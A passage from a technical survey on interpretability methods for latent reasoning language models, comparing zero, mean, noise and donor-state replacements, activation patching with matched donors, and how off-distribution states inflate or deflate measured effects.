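In the example, both native states have length 5, so replacing either with zero moves it a squared distance of 25. The mean, $(3, 0)$, is 4 units from each state, so replacing either with the mean gives a squared distance of 16. A random donor has the same state as the target half the time, which gives a squared distance of 0. The other half of the time, the donor has the other state, which is 8 units away and gives a squared distance of 64. The average squared distance for a random donor is 32.

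Replacing the state with a donor moves it, on average, twice as far in squared distance as replacing it with the mean. Removing the target's own deviation from the mean contributes one $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$, and adding the donor's deviation contributes the other. Geometrically, the first corresponds to missing information and the second to false information, but the formula doesn't show how much either one affects the answer.

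On average, matched noise moves the state as far as a donor does. Here it produces points $(3, y)$, where $y$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. Only about 24% of the draws fall within 1 unit of a real state, and many land in the gap between the two real states, where the model has never computed anything. Distance alone therefore doesn't reliably show whether a replacement is off-distribution. Of the four replacements, the mean moves the state least, and the donor is the only one that always gives a real state.

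Under the general formula, taking a donor's state from another step $s$ makes the expected squared distance $\lVert\mu_s - \mu_t\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$, so the difference between the step means adds to the displacement. The same applies to donors from a task with a different mean state.

### When all problems give nearly the same state

Under collapse, a donor's state is almost a copy of the state it replaces. Suppose all states at a step have length $R$, and the average cosine similarity between the states of two different problems is $c$. Two vectors of equal length $R$ differ by a squared distance of $2R^2(1 - \cos)$. Averaging over pairs and comparing with the donor formula gives

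$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t = (1-c)\,R^2, \qquad \lVert\mu_t\rVert^2 = c\,R^2$$

If $c = 0.95$, replacing the state with zero moves it by a squared distance of $R^2$, compared with $0.1R^2$ for a random donor's state and $0.05R^2$ for the mean. Zero therefore moves the state about three times as far as a donor does ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$). Zeroing the state may change many answers while resampling changes none, and the null result from resampling may show only that the donor's state was very close to the original.

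*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* reports similarities this high across inputs in visual models. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) attribute Coconut's poor results with Llama 3.1 8B to collapse. Coconut averaged 41.5% on four arithmetic benchmarks with that model, compared with 61.7% for written reasoning, but the two methods scored almost the same with the 3-billion-parameter Llama. A resampling experiment repeated on a larger model could therefore show a smaller effect because of collapse.

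In LatentChem, on a task of describing molecules, swapping in another molecule's latent states lowered METEOR, a score for overlap with a reference text, by only 0.0024 from about 0.156, a difference that could easily be chance. Lu and colleagues found that the swaps moved the states by a median of 7.7% of their length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.997 for states of equal length. Adding noise with 25% of the states' length had kept the score above 99% of its normal value, so by that standard the swap was too small to do much damage.

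The comparison with noise has a weakness, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Noise spreads over all directions, whereas the difference between two native states lies along directions that the model itself uses and may be more sensitive to. The small differences also contain readable information. A probe could use them to predict the number of rings in a molecule better than from the molecule's size alone. And the swaps did have an effect on the wording, since only 16.5% of the descriptions stayed exactly the same. (One changed word early in a long text can alter everything after it, so this is a much stricter test than an unchanged number.)

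Lu and colleagues also trained two latent models whose states differed more between molecules. The median swap moved these states 2.7 to 3.8 times as far as in LatentChem, or roughly 21 to 29% of their length. The description scores still changed by less than half a percent, so collapse is not the only possible reason for a small effect. But both models scored almost as well with their latent states removed, so they don't show what a swap of this size would do to a model that depends on its latent states.

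Researchers should report how similar the states are across inputs beside the effect of resampling. The average cosine is enough when the states have similar lengths. Otherwise, the average squared distance between donor and target, divided by the average squared length of a state, is more informative. Researchers should report both similarity and effect for each step, because they can differ greatly between steps. In LatentChem, the spread between molecules fell from 17.5% of the states' typical size at the first step to 2.3% by the fourth, so a swap at the first step is a much stronger intervention than one at the fourth.

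The similarity should also be measured on the same vectors that are swapped. Guo and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.68 between inputs for the latent states of their own model, and 0.96 to 0.97 for the two other designs they tested. If all states have length $R$, swapping in a random donor moves the state by an average squared distance of $0.64R^2$ in their model and only 0.06 to $0.08R^2$ in the others, so a null result for their model would be much stronger evidence that the content doesn't matter. But they swapped hidden states from inside the network, above a fixed row of placeholder slots, and these may be more or less alike than the latent states they measured.

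## States from problems chosen for their intermediate value

A random donor supplies content from the wrong problem, but the researcher doesn't know in advance what answer that content should produce. The researcher can instead write a second problem with a known intermediate result, run the model on it, and transplant the latent state from that run into the run on the original problem. If the model uses that result, its answer should change to one the researcher can calculate beforehand.

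### Building the counterfactual through the input

Transplanting a state in this way is a form of activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) traces the method to work from 2020. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way.

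Let $u(x)$ be the intermediate result of problem $x$, and let $F_x$ stand for the operations that remain after it. The correct answer is then $F_x(u(x))$. After a transplant from the donor $x'$, the predicted answer is

$$y_{\text{pred}} = F_x\big(u(x')\big)$$

so the donor's intermediate result goes through the target's remaining operations. In the arithmetic task of Liang and Pan, the target 3, 4, 5 has the intermediate value 13 and the answer 16. Its remaining operations are to multiply by 5 and add 1, modulo 50. Four donors show what a researcher can vary:

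| Donor | Intermediate value | Donor's own answer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 7 | 36 | 36 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 29 | 36 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 5 | 16 | 26 |
| 2, 6, 3 | 13 | 40 | 16 |

With the donor 2, 3, 5, the predicted answer is also the donor's own, so a change to 36 could mean that the state carried a finished answer rather than an intermediate value. The donor 2, 3, 4 separates these explanations, because a copied answer would be 29. The donor 1, 4, 3 has the same answer as the target, so a change to 26 cannot come from copying an answer. The donor 2, 6, 3 is a control with the target's intermediate value but different numbers, so the answer should stay at 16.

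The chance that damaging the state would produce the predicted answer depends on the task. In the example, multiplying by 5 modulo 50 and adding 1 can give only ten different answers. A model that misread the state as a random number and then finished the problem correctly would therefore answer 36 about 10% of the time, rather than the 2% suggested by the 50 possible values. The average rate over last numbers from 1 to 49 is roughly 5%. Some donors are useless for the same reason. For example, a donor with the intermediate value 3 predicts 16, the answer the model already gives.

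A more general way to find this baseline is to score each swap against the prediction for a different donor. The model's ordinary mistakes also sometimes match the prediction, so *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* subtracts how often the donor's answer appears under a self-swap.

### Averages over problems with the same value

A single donor contributes its own numbers and wording along with its intermediate value. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, reduced this problem by averaging over donors. If $D_v$ is the set of donor problems with intermediate value $v$, the replacement is

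$$\bar h_t(v) = \frac{1}{|D_v|}\sum_{x' \in D_v} h_t(x')$$

This is a step mean with a narrower reference set, so it keeps the shared intermediate value and blurs most of the rest.

They trained a CODI model on Llama 3.2 1B and wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems, which they filled with numbers from 1 to 10. Their evaluation set normally contained 1,000 prompts. In one template, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. Decoding the latent states showed the first value at the third state and the second value at the fifth.

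For the overwriting tests, they filled the templates with ten combinations of numbers. They replaced one state at a time with an average over prompts that shared its intermediate value, an average over prompts with other values, or a random vector. The same-value averages left accuracy unchanged. The other-value averages clearly lowered it at the third and fifth states and had no effect elsewhere. Random vectors did no harm in the last two positions, which suggests that the model has finished with its latent states by then. (The model has seven latent vectors if we count the one produced at the opening marker.)

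The comparison controls for the fact that the model never produces an averaged state itself. Both averages are artificial in this way, so artificiality alone cannot explain why only one of them lowers accuracy. The other leaves accuracy unchanged, which shows that the model does not need whatever that averaging removed.

These accuracy drops show that the wrong value is harmful, but not that the model calculates with it. Cywinski and colleagues therefore also counted how often the model gave the answer that the replacement value predicts. In the team problem, changing the fifth state from 16 to 20 should change the answer from 24 to 28, the sum of the original 8 and the new 20. They tried averages from the same template, averages from other templates, and a version that also overwrote the activations at every layer of that position. All three produced the predicted answer far more often than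 a random vector did, and the model almost never gave that answer without a replacement. The result for averages from other templates is the most convincing, because it shows that a value can be transferred between differently worded problems.

The model still didn't give the predicted answer very often. Cywinski and colleagues point out that they changed only one vector, while the prompt still led to the original answer. Their other results support this explanation. The same model, which they had also trained to answer directly, scored 36.7% on GSM8k without latent states and 41.6% with them, so the question alone is enough for most of the problems this model can solve.

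### Removing the numbers from the prompt

To block this route, the researchers also ablated the prompt. For each template, they wrote 50 versions with different numbers and averaged the model's activations over them. Averaging kept the structure of the problem but obscured the specific numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly from the averaged prompt.

Putting the problem's own latent states back in then restored accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Averages of states from other prompts with the same intermediate values did equally well, while averages from prompts with different values restored no accuracy. The same-value averages contain little about the particular problem besides its intermediate results, so those results seem to be most of what the model uses from its latent states.

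The 20% figure probably underestimates what the states can support. The averaged prompt is off-distribution, and the model's trouble with it may cause some of the lost accuracy. The last step of the team problem only adds the two intermediate values. If a problem's last step also needed another number from the question, the model couldn't solve it once the numbers were blurred, however good the latent states were.

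*Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a CODI model based on GPT-2, where even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps perform operations. This seems to conflict with finding values at the third and fifth states, but the findings would agree if the numbering in *Scratchpad Thinking* starts after the vector from the opening marker. Cywinski and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent.

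### Swapping the state at each position

Liang and Pan replaced the residual stream at one position with that of a single donor prompt, without averaging across donors. The two prompts in each pair shared the last number but had different intermediate values. The model had three layers with two attention heads each.

The table combines results from the swaps and a separate test. In that test, the answer position could attend to only one of the following positions at a time: the opening marker, the latent positions and the closing marker. With all of them blocked, the model solved 3.8% of the problems it normally solved.

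| Position | Answer changed by swap (%) | Changed to donor's answer (%) | Accuracy with only this position visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7 | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Latent state 1 | 97.5 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Latent state 2 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Latent state 3 | about half | not reported | 94 |
| Latent state 4 | not reported | not reported | 80 |
| Latent state 5 | not reported | 0.5 | 47 |
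| Latent state 6 | not reported | 0 | 28 |

At the opening marker, 91% of the answers that changed became the donor's, compared with 82% at the first latent state and 79% at the second. About a fifth of the changes at the latent states led to some other answer, and a plain flip rate would have counted those as evidence too. Even so, 71.5% is far above the roughly 5% expected from a damaged state.

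Both prompts have the same last number, so the predicted answer is also the donor's answer, and the swap could have transferred a finished answer. Another of Liang and Pan's experiments makes this unlikely. They changed the last number in a prompt and then restored the original activations at the latent positions, which repaired none of the answers. The latent positions therefore contribute nothing that depends on the last number, and a finished answer would depend on it.

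A swap at the opening marker controls the answer, yet the marker alone supports only 4.9% accuracy, because the answer position hardly reads the marker directly. It instead reads the first latent states, which read the marker.

Swapping the fifth latent state, by contrast, almost never produces the donor's answer, although a probe can read the intermediate value at all six latent positions. The fifth state does contain usable information, since the model reaches 47% accuracy when the other states are hidden. But when only the fifth state is swapped, the four earlier states already hold the original value, and the answer position can read it from them.

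### Donors with the same final answer

Wei and colleagues used the cleanest design so far to test their visual latent reasoner, CALR. They chose donors with the same final answer as the target but a different first intermediate value, and required the predicted answer to differ from the shared one. Suppose the target multiplies 3 by 4 and subtracts 2, while the donor multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts 5. Both answers are 10. If the model uses the donor's 15 and continues with the target's subtraction, it should answer 13, which is the answer to neither problem.

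Wei and colleagues replaced the second of CALR's four blocks of latent states with the donor's, but only in the copy that the model reads while generating. The model then regenerated the third and fourth blocks with access to the target question. A separate reader, which is never given the question, answered from the original first two blocks and the two regenerated ones. The donor's block could therefore affect the answer only through the regenerated blocks.

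For comparison, they placed the donor's second block directly in front of the reader and kept the original third and fourth blocks. They ran everything on two sets of 120 problems.

| Test | What they counted | Set 1 (%) | Set 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor block, later blocks regenerated | predicted answer | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Donor block shown only to the reader | predicted answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
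| Donor with the same intermediate value and a different answer | original answer | 87.5 | 82.5 |

The third test gave the same accuracy as self-swaps, so a foreign block with the right value did no measurable harm. The model completes its own problem correctly 87.5% or 82.5% of the time, so producing the predicted answer 75% and 80% of the time is close to the most the substitution could achieve. The problems were probably easier than average, since CALR solves about 63% of the full benchmark.

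The 0.8% is one problem in each set. A researcher who had run only this version, with the later blocks frozen, would have concluded that the second block's intermediate value plays no part in the answer. In fact the model used it to compute the later blocks, and the reader took the result from those. (Wei and colleagues don't report how often the original answer survived in the frozen version, so we can't tell whether the mismatched block caused other errors.)

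Other latent reasoning models may not do as well. Wei and colleagues used two training methods that Coconut does not. They hid the question half the time when training the later blocks, so information about the problem had to come through the earlier blocks, and they trained the latent states to decode into a written derivation.

### Transplants without matched donors

Chang and colleagues transplanted entire latent sequences between problems and concluded that the sequences carry reusable reasoning plans. They don't describe matching donors by intermediate value or answer, so the experiment has no predicted third answer and is closer to a swap with random donors. Their results, including those for other interventions, were as follows.

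| Intervention | Answers changed (%) | Change in log-probability of the target answer | Directional score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent states | 10.7 | −0.15 | – |
| Keep only the first | 8.7 | −0.12 | – |
| Turn an early state toward an answer | 21.5 | +0.85 | – |
| Move an early state along the gradient | 24.1 | +1.02 | – |
| Transplant a latent sequence | 2.5 | −0.05 | 48.3 |
| Transplant written reasoning | 95.0 | −4.51 | 30.0 |

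The conclusion depends on the directional score, which is higher for latent sequences than for written reasoning, but the paper doesn't define this score. If it is the share of cases in which the answer's probability moved toward the donor's answer, random movement would give about 50%, and a score of 48.3% would be no evidence of transfer. Only 2.5% of answers changed, so the model switched to the donor's answer in at most 2.5% of cases.

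The other results in the table fit better with the idea that the states' content matters little. Removing the latent sequence changed about four times as many answers as replacing it with another problem's, as we would expect if the model mainly needs a plausible sequence in the slots, or if the sequences are nearly alike. Removal changed only 10.7% of answers, so most answers don't depend on the latent states.

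Yet small gradient edits to a single early state changed more than a fifth of the answers. These edits move the state in the direction that most increases the probability of the correct answer. Transplants could still have weak effects if native states differ little along that direction. The edits show that a latent state can steer the answer, but not whether the differences between real problems' states do so, which is what the transplants test.

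### The value or the numbers behind it

A donor with a different intermediate value must have a different question, and its latent state may carry parts of that question. Suppose the target contains 3 + 5 and the donor contains 4 + 6. If the donor's state holds copies of the 4 and the 6, a later position could add them to get 10, and the model would give the predicted answer even though the state never held a 10. A control donor with the same intermediate value as the target, such as one containing 2 + 6, doesn't rule this out, because copies of the 2 and the 6 also add up to 8.

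*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) showed that such copies are common, using prompts that differ in a single token. In the looped model Ouro-1.4B, a probe trained on these prompts could tell from the last prompt position which digit had changed in 92 to 97% of cases. It did even better with a color word in a sentence unrelated to the problem. Merin examined prompt positions in looped and ordinary models, but latent states in Coconut and CODI can also attend to the question, so they probably contain similar copies.

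The copies can account for most of an apparent effect. Merin replaced only the part of the state along directions that encode a candidate value with the corresponding part of another problem's state. In one task, this moved the final answer in 28 to 35% of pairs, but in only 1 to 3% after Merin excluded the directions that encode the copied digit.

This narrower swap can still detect a value that the model uses. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which the model completes without writing the country. Swapping the directions for the country produced the predicted change 79 percentage points more often than swapping random directions. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could still read the country, but replacing the entire state there had no effect.

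Averaging over donors removes copies of the input numbers only if the donors that share an intermediate value have varied inputs. With ten combinations of numbers, as in the overwriting tests by Cywinski and colleagues, prompts that share an intermediate value may often share the numbers that produced it, and their averages would still contain those numbers. More combinations would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because larger sums come from larger numbers on average.

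Changing the operation is another way to separate the value from the numbers used to compute it. Merin pairs problems that contain the same numbers but differ in whether they add or subtract them. For a transplant, a target with 5 + 3 could receive a state from a donor with 5 − 3. Both problems contain the same numbers, so copying the numbers cannot change the answer. If the model continues with 2 instead of 8, the donor's state must have supplied either the result or the instruction to subtract.

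### When the predicted answer does not appear

Failed predictions are harder to interpret than successful ones. As in other ablations, the model may recover the original value from the prompt or from a state that the researcher didn't change. It may also solve the problem without computing that value. In the team problem, where 8 members each recruit 2 people, the model can calculate the total as 8 × 3 = 24 without computing 16, so a transplanted 20 would have no 16 to replace.

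Templates with known steps reduce this risk but don't remove it. On versions of their task with four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate values from the latent states. When they replaced the modulus 50 with a prime such as 41, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. A donor chosen for an early intermediate value may therefore test a quantity the model doesn't represent. In ordinary word problems, researchers often can't list the intermediate values with confidence.

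*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in a 9-billion-parameter multimodal model. The researchers replaced the output of one block of layers at a single token, expecting the model to continue from the donor's intermediate state. In 384 trials, the model gave the donor's final value 24 times and its intermediate value once, so they concluded that the predicted exchange had not occurred. Replacing the output with itself changed none of 128 answers, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the result. But the intermediate state may be spread over several tokens, in which case replacing one would not be enough.

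A negative result is more convincing if the researcher replaces the state everywhere the value could be and shows that the same procedure works elsewhere. Merin did both to test whether an ordinary language model, answering directly, carries an intermediate result forward through the prompt. The paired problems had the same answer but different intermediate results. Replacing the whole state at all five positions after the relevant equation, in every layer, produced the predicted answer in 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing one of the original numbers at its own position did so in 88 to 90%. When the paired problems had different answers, the same five-position swap gave the partner's answer in 8% of cases. That 8% may come from an early trace of the answer itself, but without the same-answer pairs it could have been taken as evidence of an intermediate result.

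## How off-distribution states distort effect sizes

In the successful transplants, the model received a state much like the ones it normally produces, and it went on calculating. Other replacements are less like those states, and the model's response to the mismatch becomes part of the measured effect. If the foreign state breaks later computation, the model loses more than the information the original state held, which inflates the effect size. The effect size is too small when the model doesn't use the foreign state or reaches the answer another way, because the original state then looks less important than it was in the native run.

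Wei and colleagues' test of RoT, a visual latent reasoner, on 300 math problems gives a clear example of an inflated effect size. Replacing RoT's latent states with random vectors of the same length cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with states from other problems left it at 42%. The random vectors can't have removed more information about the current problem than the swapped states did, so nearly all of the 42-point drop comes from the vectors being off-distribution.

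Removing fewer latent states can even do more damage. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give the example of a man who draws 5 pails of water in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, at 5 liters each. With all six latent states, the model correctly answers 55. It still answers 55 when they stop it after two states, but answers 165 when they stop it after three. The third state can't have held anything essential, because the model answered correctly with only the first two.

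Deflation is harder to notice than inflation because the model's output still looks normal. *Causal scrubbing* describes a backup module that takes over when another module outputs zero, which can deflate the measured effect. Inflation and deflation can also occur in the same experiment. A replacement may break the computation on some problems while the model solves others from the question, so the average effect looks moderate.

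### How damage spreads through later steps

A latent reasoning model is especially prone to inflation because it feeds its states back. Let $\delta_t$ be the displacement caused by overwriting step $t$. For small displacements, the change at a later step $s$ is roughly

$$\delta_s \approx \sum_{r=t}^{s-1} J_{s,r}\,\delta_r$$

where the matrix $J_{s,r}$ describes how strongly step $s$ responds to a change at step $r$. The sum is there because attention lets each step read all the earlier ones, including those that the first change has already disturbed.

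Suppose each step receives half of every earlier displacement, and all these contributions point the same way. An initial displacement of 1 then produces a displacement of 0.5 at the next step, which grows to 0.75, 1.13 and 1.69 over the following three. In practice the contributions may partly cancel, and some models, such as Huginn, pull a disturbed state back.

Off-distribution states can also distort comparisons between steps. Overwriting the first of six states can disturb the five after it, while overwriting the last disturbs none. The measured effects may therefore shrink from the first step to the last even if all six states hold equally important content. Cywinski and colleagues found that random vectors did no harm in the last two positions, perhaps partly because little latent computation remained to disrupt.

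Coconut and CODI both normalize each state before passing it on, so a later state computed from nonsense still has about the usual length. To detect the damage, a researcher has to look at the state's direction or at what the model does with it.

### Deleted information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish between deletion and spoofing. An off-distribution state inflates effect sizes mostly through spoofing, in which the replacement conflicts with what the rest of the network has computed.

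They separate the two with the least damaging constant:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with $a$ in place of the native value, and $\mathcal L$ measures how far apart the two are. If a replacement gives a higher loss than $a^*$, the excess counts as spoofing, whether the replacement is zero, the mean or a value from a random donor. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

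The comparison covered GPT-2's attention heads and network blocks and used the John and Mary sentences. The matched inputs in the table are the same sentences with other names.

| Replacement | Best constant's loss as a share of this method's loss, median (%) | Rank correlation with matched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Value from a random input | 17.7 | 0.828 |
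| Value from a matched input | 88.9 | 1 |
| Best constant | 100 | 0.907 |

For the median component, about eight-ninths of the loss from zeroing was therefore avoidable. If the output depended linearly on the component and the loss were squared error, the mean would be the best constant, and a value from a random input would produce exactly twice the loss. The best constant's loss would then be 100% of the loss from the mean and 50% of the loss from the random input. The observed figures of 33.0% and 17.7% are far lower, so the network's nonlinear response accounts for much of the damage.

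Inflation also changes which components look important. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing, using the best constant instead of Gaussian noise to damage the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the most important group of five attention layers at the last token restored 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. The average for a range of middle layers was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. If the best constant is more accurate, noise understated the effects of the strong components and overstated those of the weak ones.

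Applied to a latent slot, the method would search for a single vector, or one per step, to use in every problem. The vector couldn't encode anything specific to the current problem, but it could encode information about the task. Gradient descent might find a vector that acts as an instruction to answer directly from the question, much as a learned pause token could. The ablation would then underestimate how much the model normally uses its own states. The best constant may also be a state the model can't produce. Researchers should score it on problems not used in the search.

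Optimal ablation did less well in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. The benchmark scores each method by how closely its circuits reproduce the full model's behavior across many circuit sizes. A score of 0 is best, and random circuits score about 0.7. With GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, one search method scored 0.30 using optimal constants, 0.29 using means and 0.03 using values from matched inputs. With Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the scores were 0.11, 0.21 and 0.07, in the same order.

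The test favored matched inputs, though, because Mueller and colleagues also used them to evaluate the finished circuits, and they say they expected this result. In a model built to contain a known circuit, where they could check the chosen connections directly, the order changed, with means scoring 0.78 out of 1, optimal constants 0.77 and matched inputs 0.73. Li and Janson fit the constants together with the circuit, but Mueller and colleagues also fitted them separately to save computation. They prefer matched inputs because these only set a component to a value it would really take.

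### One model, five kinds of run

Visual latent reasoners show how much the choice of replacement can matter. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues tested four model designs that produce latent states while answering questions about images. In training, these models learn to imitate target states computed from a helper image, often a crop of the relevant region. The researchers replaced the models' own states with zeros, standard Gaussian noise, or target states from an unrelated image, or skipped the latent slots.

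The Monet results are from after supervised training and before reinforcement learning. VisCoT is a main source of training data for three of the four designs, including Monet. BLINK and V* test perception and fine detail, and GQA has questions that take several steps to answer.

| States in the slots | VisCoT (%) | BLINK (%) | V* (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 76 | 60 | 75 | 70.2 |
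| From an unrelated image | 75 | 59 | 77 | 69.8 |
| Noise | 71 | 57 | 76 | 41.7 |
| Zeros | 41 | 50 | 77 | 33.8 |
| Slots skipped | 78 | 57 | 78 | 33.1 |

Replacing Monet's latent states with zeros lowers its accuracy on VisCoT by 35 points, while replacing them with states from unrelated images lowers it by one point. The unrelated states contain no more information about the question than zeros do, so nearly all of the 35-point loss must overstate how much Monet depends on its latent states. On V*, zeros do not lower Monet's accuracy. Skipping the latent slots is harmless on VisCoT but more than halves accuracy on GQA, so deletion isn't reliably less disruptive either.

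The unrelated-image states come from the training procedure's target states rather than from a native run, so they are not quite resampled states in the sense used so far. They are still the kind of vector the model was trained to produce.

After reinforcement learning, Monet scored 83% on VisCoT with its own states and 85% with zeros, so further training had removed the weakness. Zeros still raised the share of attention that Monet's next reasoning tokens gave to the latent positions, from 1.9% to 7.1%. In LanteRn, another of the four designs, the share rose from 0.05% to 4.3% in the first quarter of the layers. These increases fit the earlier calculation that a zero vector takes up attention but contributes nothing. But the reinforcement-trained Monet kept its accuracy, so the extra attention alone doesn't explain the collapse to 41%.

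### Does one harmless replacement settle the matter?

Viveiros and colleagues argue that if even one uninformative replacement preserves accuracy, the native states are unnecessary for that level of performance. The argument is sound, because if the states were necessary, every uninformative replacement would lower accuracy. Finding other replacements that do lower accuracy doesn't change this conclusion, since the replacements themselves may cause the drop.

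This is the reasoning behind the optimal constant, applied to a few candidates instead of a search. It also applies to an average over donors. If unrelated-image states give Monet 75% on average, at least one fixed set of them must give 75% or more when used for every question. Skipping the slots differs because it changes the sequence length and puts no value in the slot.

The evidence that replacements preserve accuracy is weaker than the argument that relies on it. Across 18 combinations of model and benchmark, Viveiros and colleagues never found the native run significantly better than all four replacements. But V* has only 191 questions, so if two runs differed in correctness on 10% of them, accuracy would have to drop by about 4 points for the difference to be significant. Using the best of four noisy scores also makes it more likely that a replacement matches the native run by luck.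 Neither problem is serious on VisCoT, which has 3,000 questions.

Li and Janson's measure is also stricter. It compares the model's predictions after ablation with its normal predictions, so a replacement that changes many answers would count as harmful even if accuracy stayed the same.

A latent state may influence a model's answer even when it is unnecessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealized model, that replacing any one component's contribution with another input's can flip a decision even though removing any one component never does. For example, suppose a model answers "no" when a score is negative, and two latent states each contribute −0.5, for a total of −1. Zeroing either contribution leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Replacing either one with +1, taken from a problem whose answer is "yes", raises the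 total to +0.5 and changes the answer to "yes".

A donor that leaves the answers unchanged is therefore better evidence of little influence than a constant is, provided that the donor's content really differs. Wei and colleagues took a similar precaution when training their model CALR. At one stage, they tested whether the later blocks of latent states depended on the earlier ones by zeroing the earlier blocks and by swapping them with another problem's. Both changes had to lower accuracy by at least 3 points in two consecutive checks on 200 problems, so a model that merely broke down on zeros would not have passed.

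### A near-zero state that caused repetition

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, You Li, Chen and colleagues reached similar conclusions about Monet and Mirage, a model trained for particular tasks such as planning a route around obstacles. For Monet, they wrote the same vector into every latent position of every problem. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks. These small changes are strong evidence that Monet can do without its own latent states on these tasks.

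You Li and colleagues tested four replacements for the latent states in Mirage, using models from both training stages: a shared vector, added noise, matched noise, and a near-zero value. Only the near-zero value in the second-stage model caused a dramatic drop in performance, and the model began to repeat itself. They attribute this to the strength of the intervention, and the harmless results from the other replacements support that explanation. An accuracy score alone would have counted the repetition as wrong answers and made the latent states look essential.

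The effect of a near-zero replacement also depends on its exact value. If every entry of the state is $c$, RMS normalization turns each one into $c/\sqrt{c^2+\varepsilon}$ before the learned scale applies. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, a value of 0.01 becomes 0.995, 0.001 becomes 0.71 and 0.0001 becomes 0.10. The first layer could therefore receive anything from almost nothing to a constant vector of full size.

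### When the states carry needed information

To test whether large effects are always artifacts, as the results so far might suggest, Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn on tasks where the target states held information the model couldn't easily get elsewhere. In one version, they masked the relevant region of the input image but kept the helper image that showed it. In the other, the model saw a Tetris-like shape and a rotated copy, and had to choose the option that applied the same rotation to a new shape. The helper image demonstrated the rotation.

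| States in the slots | Original images (%) | Masked images (%) | Tetris task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the correct helper image | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| The model's own | – | – | 33 |
| From an unrelated helper image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Separate model with pause tokens | 79 | 59 | 34 |

On masked images, the three replacements lower accuracy by 14 to 16 points, to about the 59% reached by the pause-token model, which never had the helper information. Most of this drop probably comes from lost information, because a foreign state that also disrupted the computation would have pushed accuracy below 59%.

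The Tetris result is harder to interpret. Replacing the correct helper states with zeros lowers accuracy by 61 points, but the pause-token model scores 34%, so the information in those states seems to account for about 52 of the points. The other 9 may reflect the trained model's dependence on having plausible states in the slots. Zeroing the model's own states also seems to overstate their contribution to reasoning. It lowers accuracy from 33% to 25%, which is chance level on four options, yet a model trained without any such states does just as well as the native run.

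LanteRn's own states were of little use because they had collapsed. On the Tetris task, their average cosine similarity across problems was 0.98. When the researchers ranked the target states by similarity to a generated one, the correct target was in the top ten 2.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% by chance. On VisCoT, the similarity across problems was between 0.82 and 0.98 in every model, and the correct target was in the top ten at most 10% of the time.

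Errors carried from step to step seem to be part of the cause. When the researchers gave another model, LVR, its first four target states and let it continue alone, the cosine similarity between its fifth state and the correct target was 0.52, compared with 0.47 when it had generated all the states itself. The difference is small, but it shows that errors in earlier states made later ones worse even without ablation.

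### Removing and amplifying Coconut's states

Text models show the same dependence on the task: removing Coconut's latent states hardly affected the graph task but badly hurt arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues repeated the arithmetic test with Llama 3.2 1B as the base model:

| Model | GPT-2, native (%) | GPT-2, states removed (%) | Llama, native (%) | Llama, states removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
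| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Pause tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 3.9 |

With Llama, removing the pause tokens, which are the same in every problem, lowered the score by 22.9 points, slightly more than the 21.1 points that Coconut lost. The tokens give the model extra positions to compute in, so the loss isn't purely an artifact. But a loss this large can occur even when the slots carry no fed-back reasoning.

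A second test on the Llama models supports the same conclusion. Aswal and colleagues tried to restore Coconut's original output on arithmetic by pasting activations into a run on another problem, but even replacing all the latent positions had a negligible effect. This suggests that the positions hold little that could restore the answer, even though deleting them makes them look essential. The restoration test may understate their effect, however, because the other problem's question was still in the context and could have influenced the output.

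They also amplified part of the state. If the columns of $B$ are the directions to which the loss is most sensitive, the edited state is

$$\tilde h = h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^\top h$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the component along those directions, and values above 1, up to 100, enlarge it. On arithmetic, removing the sensitive component lowered accuracy, but removing a random one did not. Strong amplification, however, flipped answers about as often along random directions as along sensitive ones.

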